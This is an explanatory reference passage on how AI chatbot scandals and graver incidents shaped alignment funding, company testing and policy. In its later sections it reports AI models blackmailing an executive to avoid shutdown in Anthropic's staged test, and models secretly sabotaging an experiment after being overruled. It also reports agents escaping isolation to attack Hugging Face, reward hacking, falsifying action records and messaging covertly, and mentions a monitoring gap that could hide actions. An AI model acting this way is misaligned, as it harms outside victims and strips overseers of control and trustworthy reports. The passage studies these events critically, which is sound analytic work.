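Researchers have found the effect repeatedly since then. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 unrelated prompts, eight times each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. These rates aren't directly comparable with Betley's, because the questions and scoring differed.

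To find out what training had changed, Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features, each responding to some pattern in text. One of the features that became more active in the misaligned models seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Some models that wrote out their reasoning before answering referred to an "edgy persona" or a "bad boy".

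These findings could explain why instructions about tone led Grok to praise Hitler. If a model has learned to associate many kinds of bad conduct with one sort of character, pushing it toward one kind could bring out the others. But Betley and Wang changed their models by training, whereas xAI had changed Grok's instructions, and nobody outside xAI could check whether a similar feature was active in Grok.

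The experiments also contain some evidence that such problems are easy to patch. Wang and colleagues found that 200 examples of good behavior were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. When they rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, which is closer to how accidents might happen in practice, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. But the toxic feature sometimes revealed that training was going wrong while the model still passed ordinary tests of its answers.

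### The reasons funders gave

Three large commitments to alignment research came with detailed public explanations: OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

| Commitment | Announced | Resources | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years | Existing methods will not control systems much smarter than people |
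| Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | Early 2025 | About $40 million over five months | AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million at first, later over £27 million | Future systems may act in ways that people cannot understand or control |

None of the three documents names a chatbot failure. This is most surprising in OpenAI's case, because the company announced its team only five months after a chatbot running on its model threatened users. It said the team's work would be in addition to its efforts to make ChatGPT and other current models safer. OpenAI evidently saw misbehaving chatbots and uncontrollable superintelligence as separate problems, to be handled by different teams.

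OpenAI's promise also shows that an announcement is poor evidence of money spent. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20 percent. One of them said OpenAI never made clear how the figure would be calculated, and that it could have meant 5 percent a year for four years. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, a purely illustrative assumption, 5 percent of the 2023 amount would have shrunk to about 0.6 percent of the total three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of announcing it, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*, which cites CNBC.

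Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving according to the grant directory Granted AI, closed its call for grant applications on April 15, 2025. That was ten days before OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o, so neither of that year's chatbot scandals could have prompted the call. Sydney could have, but the call was mainly concerned with AI systems that could do most office work within a few years, and later systems far beyond human ability.

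The call did, however, cover research on problems like Sydney's. Open Philanthropy wrote that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably followed their safety specifications. One of the subjects it most wanted to fund was finding inputs that make an AI agent do what its developers tried to prevent, especially inputs that might arise in ordinary use. A long conversation that leads a search engine's chatbot to act like a jealous lover is a simple example. A scandal can therefore give alignment researchers examples to study even if it did not bring in their funding.

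The British government launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Grok had praised Hitler three weeks earlier, but by the launch the institute had lined up partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which would normally take much longer than three weeks. The White House is a better candidate for an outside influence. It had called for similar funding a week before the launch, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. Even that call came too late to have started the project, though it may have helped to justify it.

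In its press release, the UK government argued that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, and that solving alignment would remove this obstacle. Chatbot scandals could plausibly add to the lack of trust, because a business that has seen Grok praise Hitler may hesitate to give its customers a chatbot. But false answers and data leaks also damage trust, and the government's argument does not depend on any particular incident.

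The project grew in February 2026, when OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The total of more than £27 million supported 60 projects in eight countries, or roughly £450,000 per project. These two companies had built the chatbots in three of the four best-known scandals, but Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had joined earlier without a comparable embarrassment, so a scandal was not necessary for a company to contribute. Capacity expected a second round of grants later in 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute describes a similar program that year as unlikely.

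### What the companies started testing

A scandal's influence is easiest to see in company testing. OpenAI explicitly presented its new tests for sycophancy as a response to the GPT-4o episode. Before then, it had used its evaluations of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It now promised to block launches over bad behavior, including deception and hallucination, even on the basis of indirect measurements or staff impressions. It also planned an early testing phase that users could join to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle changes.

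Some of this is ordinary quality control. Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". But the new rule about deception goes further. A team that suspects a future model of deceiving its testers will probably not have conclusive proof, so it may matter that OpenAI has agreed to act on weaker evidence. However, OpenAI set this rule for itself and decides whether it has followed it.

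The table compares how three versions of xAI's safety policy deal with the risk of losing control of a model. The *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) dates from February 2025, before the GPT-4o and Grok scandals. The *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed on August 20, about six weeks after MechaHitler, and the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect in June 2026.

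| Subject of the test | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure | Lies in fewer than 50 percent of cases, given as an example of a limit | Lies in fewer than 50 percent of cases | Training against deception, with no numerical limit in the section on loss of control |
| Seeking power or resisting correction | Tests with example limits | No specific test | No specific test |
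| Sycophancy | Not mentioned | A test, with no limit | Training against sycophancy, with no numerical limit in the section on loss of control |

xAI's sycophancy test came directly from a scandal at OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI cited OpenAI's post about GPT-4o as evidence that real products had shown sycophancy. Its discussion of loss of control does not mention Grok's own "MechaHitler" outburst six weeks earlier. xAI presented Grok's presence on X as an advantage, because the public could comment on its answers and the company could respond quickly. It also made the remarkable claim, so soon after the outburst, that its models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings.

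Meanwhile, xAI dropped its plan to test whether Grok valued power or would accept correction. Those questions are much closer to the central worry of alignment research than flattery is. Nothing suggests that the sycophancy test replaced the earlier tests, and xAI may have dropped them because it found them unreliable. Still, their loss should be weighed against any gain for alignment from the new test.

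xAI's limits were easy to meet. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which xAI published the same day, reports that Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases on MASK, which was within the limit. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

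xAI measured sycophancy with Sharma's test, which adds misleading hints to questions. For example, a user might ask which element is missing from a list of those in sodium bicarbonate and suggest nitrogen, when the answer is oxygen. These hints changed Grok 4's accuracy by about 7 percent on average. The test is useful, but it probably would not have caught MechaHitler, because a model could do well on such questions and still copy the tone of a racist post.

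xAI's main safeguard against lying and sycophancy in August 2025 was to forbid them in the system prompt, the same place where three lines had caused the trouble in July. By April 2026 the company had moved to a deeper fix. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a second model that judges how serious a harmful tendency is and reduces the reward during training. This can change the model itself, although it teaches the model to avoid only what the judge notices.

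xAI also had reasons for publishing a framework that had nothing to do with chatbot scandals. In February 2025 it had promised an updated policy within three months, and it was late. Fortune (2025) covered criticism in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. By June 2026, the company was using terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The citation of GPT-4o makes it fairly clear why sycophancy appears in the framework, but not why the framework exists.

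### Where product work and alignment research meet

Product teams want to know how often their current model flatters people and how to reduce it. OpenAI's launch tests and xAI's sycophancy score serve that purpose. Alignment researchers study why training produces flattery, and whether the remedy will still work on a model that understands more than the people who judge it. Research on persona vectors and emergent misalignment is relevant to those questions, although product teams could use the results too.

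Sycophancy connects chatbot scandals to alignment research because its usual cause doesn't depend on the product. People reward answers they like, and they can't always tell whether an answer is good. OpenAI gave a more general version of this problem as its reason for creating the Superalignment team in 2023, since training on human feedback relies on people being able to supervise the model. Open Philanthropy wanted research on AI systems that trick human raters into giving them undeserved high scores. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan to please its user is a mild case of the same problem, and researchers can study it now with thousands of ordinary people and little danger.

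But a company can reduce flattery without learning anything about the general problem. It could add examples of blunt answers to its training data and stop once the sycophancy score fell. The work would help alignment more if the company also checked whether the model had become honest or had only learned what the test looks for. It could test the model on questions whose answers an expert could check but the human raters could not. It could also measure the model's activations as well as its replies, provided that the persona vector tracks sycophancy.

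### The missing comparison

Nobody knows how fast research on sycophancy would have grown if OpenAI had never released the flattering version of GPT-4o. It might have grown just as fast, because hundreds of millions of people were starting to ask chatbots for personal advice. One way to estimate the scandal's effect is to compare the growth in papers about sycophancy after April 2025 with the growth in papers about a similar problem that had no scandal. Suppose, with invented figures, that papers on sycophancy rose from 20 a month to 60, while papers on chatbots' overconfidence rose from 20 to 40. If both subjects would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the scandal accounts for about 20 papers a month.

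That assumption would be hard to defend. Reports of suicides and delusions also drew attention to sycophancy in 2025, which would make the harmless scandal's effect look larger than it was. The comparison could instead understate the effect if researchers who read about GPT-4o also became interested in overconfidence. And sycophancy research could grow without any increase in total alignment research if scientists had merely switched from other alignment problems.

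There have been too few large funding commitments for even a rough comparison of this kind. The best evidence would be private drafts of funding proposals, minutes of meetings, and what foundation staff discussed among themselves in the weeks after the Sydney scandal. For example, a scandal could have persuaded one official to take a meeting about alignment, and the eventual funding announcement would not mention it.

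## Do graver AI incidents get a different response?

Sydney's threats and Grok's praise of Hitler led to letters and speeches but no new law, and nobody has shown that either led to more money for alignment research. Comparing them with more serious events may show what they lacked. In 2025 Anthropic staged a failure in a laboratory that was more alarming than anything Sydney wrote. In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step, broke into a real company's systems.

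### A staged blackmail

Anthropic's researchers invented a company and gave a model a job there, with a business goal, confidential information and the ability to send email. The model then learned that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair. The setup discouraged it from discussing the threat with human colleagues, which left blackmail as an obvious way out. A Claude model threatened to send evidence of the affair to others at the company, including the board. According to VentureBeat, it wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

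According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in this scenario 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. In a deliberately more extreme version, the models could kill an executive by canceling an emergency alert.

Outsiders could not measure Sydney's threats this way because they could not rerun the conversations. Anthropic could repeat its scenario many times and try it on competitors' models, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a flaw in one product.

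Critics, including Weiss-Blatt, usually object that the researchers engineered the result. Fortune (2025) had called an earlier version of the test, from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, "fictional and highly contrived". The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't predict how office software will behave, but safety training still failed to stop these models from using blackmail once it became the obvious route to a goal.

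The demonstration did lead to alignment work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also built new test scenarios in which models misbehaved. In one, a model working on a fictional AI project objects to an experiment, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One other model hid an action once, and the remaining ten hid nothing in 200 runs.

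Lynch and colleagues call such results "early warning signs", not real incidents. They were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario as they went, so they caution against using the rates to rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test. They mention a milder, unstaged case in which a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software library and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

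A staged test gives developers a precise problem to fix and places little burden on them. But it has no victim who can complain to the police or a senator.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It had cut the models off from the internet but had switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

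Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their actions, though on a small scale.

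The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already got the required answer by cheating. They had read that the scoring system would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scoring system made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

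OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend. GPT-4o's flattery came from a similar gap between what OpenAI scored and what it wanted. The agents' recorded reasoning also shows how they judged the attack, which is evidence that no chatbot scandal provided. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others called it unethical and refused to take part.

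The attack's consequences were closer to those of a minor scandal than a disaster. Nobody was hurt. The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But the agents had carried out an attack instead of only describing what they might do, and their victim was another company.

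OpenAI also had warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' messages, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate. The repairs had removed a symptom for about three days, and their apparent success contributed to a more serious failure.

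Other cases soon came to light. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September, OpenAI said that agents collecting information from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks (The Insider, *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

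### What it cost the companies

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 19, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also expanded the automated monitoring of its agents, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It described the costs and delays to its research as significant.

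A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1. OpenAI said this pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days, roughly a third of the time between July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and October 1. The pauses did not cover exactly the same work. Microsoft and xAI announced nothing comparable after their chatbots' outbursts.

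OpenAI moved employees to security, safety and alignment, and began training its models to address the behavior investigators had found. It now rewards a model for recognizing that a task is broken and asking for help or stopping. It also trains agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. These measures address what the agents did as well as how they got out, so they are much closer to alignment research than a limit on conversation length is.

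Outsiders could check only some of this work. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. That same month, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

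Company leaders also began asking for restraint. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used Kingdon's term "policy window" in the title of *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which asked Congress for rules based on what AI systems can do. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A public appeal called "Pacing the Frontier" also drew attention to the danger.

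### What governments did

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its part on July 21. That day Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models before release. On July 23, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would require audits and incident reports and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

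On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to produce documents. He accused the company of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving, although METR's assessment had not determined when OpenAI knew. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, according to the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

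President Trump went the other way, calling the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On September 29, he and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of protection:

- controls that track a model's alignment and keep it from hacking other systems;
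- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work;
- outside auditors;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord mentions alignment, which no official who responded to Grok's outburst in July 2025 is known to have done. But it is only 308 words long and includes no means of enforcement. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that in early December the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have the committee meet by January 31, 2027.

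Trump also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend policy. It began by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton then said the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

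No federal law on advanced AI had followed by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, but that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author was still rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican partner. House members from both parties had also formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress about them.

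California acted sooner, enacting the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products on September 9, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The attack probably did not prompt the law, which came only seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, because legislators rarely draft and pass a bill that fast. Rules for auditors also don't determine whether a developer has to hire one. The FRONTIER Act would settle that question for the largest companies.

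| | Sydney, February 2023 | Grok, July 2025 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the company contained it | Three days after Roose's conversation | About 16 hours | More than a week after the agents entered Hugging Face |
| Cost to the company | Shorter conversations, for a few weeks | A temporary shutdown and new instructions | About 25 days of paused training, delays and more monitoring |
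| Government response | No known investigation of the threats | A court order in Turkey, letters in the United States | Bills within two days, a Senate investigation and a voluntary accord |
| Work on the underlying behavior | Little that the company disclosed | Tests of which instructions mattered | New training against cheating and following unauthorized instructions |

OpenAI took longest to contain its incident because the failure happened during tests that nobody outside the company could watch, whereas millions of people could see what Grok was posting. OpenAI had also not applied its best monitoring to those tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

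### Was it the attack that made the difference?

The US government was already worried about advanced AI before July. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials on its most capable model in April, which made them more worried about national security. In June, Trump asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review, and his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the month as an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. The administration lifted the controls within weeks, but they were much more forceful than the accord it signed after the attack, so the White House had reacted more strongly to models' capabilities than to anything models were known to have done.

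Greater capability also helps explain OpenAI's first pause. The company was responding both to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It might have tightened its controls for Astra even if its agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

Congress had also started work before the attack. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors released on June 4, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), though the attack may have helped the bill advance. Baker Botts counts the FTC's investigation of several leading AI companies among the enforcement efforts that intensified after the breaches, but the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which existing law prohibits.

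An outside victim made it easier for officials to act. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that an AI company was involved, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Breaking into a computer system is a crime that government agencies already handle. Clayton could tell developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible," without first settling what alignment means. Microsoft's chatbot had only threatened people, and no agency regulated that.

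The more immediate trigger for the surge of political interest in September was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him publicly, writing that "AI could kill all humans". Hubinger had argued in 2022 that a warning shot could influence AI companies without any new law. The Korea Times reported that more lawmakers responded than after earlier warnings from employees, including some who rarely join debates about AI. Still, Coxon spoke seven weeks after people learned that AI agents could attack another company, and his warning might have had less effect without that example.

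Chatbot scandals might have prepared people for the attack, but there is little evidence that they did. Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue", the phrase journalists had used for Bing and Copilot. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a term from alignment researchers. The familiar vocabulary may have helped people understand the attack quickly. But when two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, they cited Hugging Face, a much stronger example than any chatbot's remarks.

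The reverse effect, in which a serious incident changes how officials treat minor ones, may be clearer. In October The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. A few months earlier this might have been a funny story about bureaucracy, but Clayton cited it as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

More attention has not clearly led to more money for alignment research. The proposals that followed the attack mostly concern audits, incident reports, shutdown powers and liability. OpenAI and its competitors may do more alignment work to satisfy such rules, but researchers outside the companies would need separate funding.

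### When is "a misconfigured test" the right explanation?

People described the 2026 intrusions in reassuring language too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents had also used an application on Modal, a cloud computing service. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Willison files such cases under "accidental cyberattacks". Anthropic attributed its three intrusions to a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner that left the test connected to the internet, and OpenAI blamed its September incident on a configuration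 error.

All of these statements may be accurate, but a configuration error explains only how an agent could reach a real company, not why it attacked. If a developer tells a model to break into practice targets and a mistake puts real companies in their place, the model may be doing what it was told, and the right remedy is a better test. A configuration error is not an adequate explanation if the model has good evidence that its target is real or off limits and carries on.

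By that standard, a faulty test cannot fully explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were given a practice exercise, and some recognized that a real company was outside its scope. The lack of malice isn't very reassuring either, because alignment researchers mainly worry about systems that do harm while pursuing some other goal.

The missing safeguards did matter. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This supports the company's view that customers faced a much smaller risk, but it doesn't show that they faced none. If, hypothetically, 600 of 1,200 agents would join an attack without those safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to draw in others.

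Configuration errors also become a less convincing explanation when they recur. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and the agents found more ways out. Their success shows that the barriers were weak, but not that the agents would have tried to escape unasked. The July agents had no instruction to escape. OpenAI can correct each faulty setting it finds, but it also has to know whether its agents will stay within their task when it misses one.

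## What would make the next scandal more useful?

Advocates of alignment research can affect how well people understand the next AI failure and what proposals are ready when it happens, though they can't choose how serious it will be. Some of them think this preparation matters more than the event itself.

### Elmore's model

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. She argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know that such an event would mean AI is dangerous, recognize it quickly, and can see what to do next.

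Her best example is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She worked in another field, but she knew the debates about whether a machine could learn human language, and she knew that ChatGPT's developers had not programmed any rules of grammar into it. When she saw it hold a conversation, she concluded that much of human thinking might emerge from larger models alone. She quit her job and started PauseAI US within months. She compares her earlier beliefs to a row of dominoes and thinks setting them up had been most of the work.

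She expects confusion without such preparation. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculated that this would minimize cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

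A chatbot scandal causes less confusion of this kind, since nobody doubted that Sydney's threats came from a chatbot. People still had to decide what the threats meant, and Elmore points out that even specialists fail at this. By her account, people in AI safety had long agreed that if a model deceived its developers about its aims, it would be time to stop. When Anthropic's researchers reported an experiment in which a model did something like this, experts argued about whether it was what they had feared, and the opportunity to stop passed.

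Elmore's model is hard to test, because we can always say afterwards that whoever reacted must have been prepared. It also has to allow for surprise. One commenter noted that an event that fits people's expectations too neatly may teach them nothing, while one that is too shocking may make them deny it. Elmore's advice to teach people a general view of the danger partly deals with this, because they can then know what an event would mean without expecting it to happen. She wants to avoid teaching particular scenarios, which people tend to mistake for predictions.

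Another commenter agreed with much of this but thought that preparing for windows of opportunity takes different work from steady persuasion. If politics moves in sudden jumps, the commenter argued, advocates should have finished proposals ready and get to know officials before asking them for anything. They should also avoid statements that might sound reasonable during a crisis but would make people trust them less now. Elmore accepted these suggestions but replied that people who have done no groundwork cannot expect strangers to believe their account of an event after it happens.

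The commenter's point is especially strong for minor scandals. The public pays attention for a few days, which is enough time to send a finished proposal to an interested legislator but not to teach anyone a new view of AI. Whether any legislator is interested depends on the persuasion Elmore recommends.

### Eight criteria, applied to three scandals

The 2026 essay that grades possible AI disasters by whether they would be visceral and sudden has eight criteria in all. Its writers want an event to lead to a halt in frontier AI development, and they think it would need to be:

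- **likely**, or at least plausible;
- **timely**, meaning early enough for people to respond;
- **visceral**, so that it makes a strong impression;
- **sudden**, so that people don't get used to it gradually;
- **unexpected**, or well outside what the audience thought plausible;
- **attributed to AI**, whether or not AI was really responsible;
- **a cause of backlash**, making people hostile to further AI development and not eager for more;
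- **matched by a ready response**, with well-placed people to argue for it.

The writers used the first seven criteria to grade events such as pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks. They left out the eighth because it depends more on preparation than on the event. They concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

One of their comparisons offers some hope that harmless failures can matter. In 2021, criminals took over the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. The attack did no physical damage, but it led to panic buying and lines at gas stations. It made a much stronger impression on the public than a 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The writers infer that disruption to everyday life matters more than physical damage. Sydney disrupted hardly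 anyone's life, so the comparison is less encouraging for scandals like it.

The essay did not grade chatbot scandals, so the grades in this table are this reference's own.

| Criterion | Sydney, February 2023 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
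| Attributed to AI | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Backlash | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| Response ready | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The first two rows are easy, because the events did happen, and at a time when developers could still switch their systems off.

It is doubtful that Sydney caused a backlash, because many people liked it. Within days, users were asking Microsoft for longer conversations, and the researchers who called for a pause that March had reasons besides Sydney. The Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices, but no American agency had a specific mandate for chatbots. No bill or research program is known to have been prepared for such an event.

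GPT-4o's flattery was mostly funny, so it is a doubtful example of a visceral failure, though some of it was disturbing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Researchers had already measured sycophancy in 2023, so the failure surprised them less than the public. There was no backlash against AI development, and some customers later wanted GPT-4o back. Companies could respond by adopting existing sycophancy tests, but that would not provide new laws or research funding.

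Grok's outburst was only partly unexpected, since the chatbot had been bringing up "white genocide" two months earlier. Musk had also announced on July 4 that users would "notice a difference" in its answers, according to Maginative, though few can have expected it to call itself MechaHitler. The cause is doubtful because people could blame Musk or a careless employee. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI called the outburst an isolated incident and blamed the system prompt, which encouraged a narrow reading. Much of the anger was about one company, xAI, and the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI within a week. New York's legislature had just passed an AI bill, but it addressed catastrophic risks and had little to do with a chatbot praising Hitler.

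The criteria are the writers' judgment, not the result of a study, and other people could reasonably grade these cases differently. Adding up the yeses would be a mistake, since one missing condition can make a warning fail. Still, all three scandals did well at getting attention and badly on the last two rows. Advocates have little control over backlash, but they can prepare a response.

### Proposals written in advance

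Nuclear accidents provide some evidence that preparation helps. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries about accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The agency also existed in 2011, but the Fukushima accident, which received the same maximum severity rating, led only to a nonbinding plan. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed many borders, and the accident had exposed an obvious gap, because no country had been obliged to warn its neighbors.

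After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up an institute whose staff inspected plants and compared their performance. After the larger accident at Chernobyl seven years later, the world's nuclear operators used the institute as a model for an international association. A minor chatbot scandal could be similarly useful if it led to a good test or a reporting system that people could expand after something worse.

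For alignment research, the simplest thing to prepare is a call for proposals, with a budget, a list of questions and reviewers who have agreed to serve. A foundation or research agency could open it within a week of a scandal. In 2023, such a call would have given anyone alarmed by Sydney something specific to fund, though it would not have created demand for research. Advocates could also draft a short clause requiring developers to let outside researchers study a model after a public failure. Legislators can add a short proposal to a larger bill already in progress, as they did with the European ban on nudification apps.

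*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests agreeing in advance that a particular event should be a tipping point for action. The agreement should be modest, because no chatbot scandal will convert the skeptics. In a study the post cites, they said that even an escalating series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate of doom only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. But they might agree to an outside investigation whenever a company's chatbot repeats a behavior that the company said it had fixed. The agreement would have to name who decides whether this has happened, or people would argue about it, as Elmore says they did over the deceptive model.

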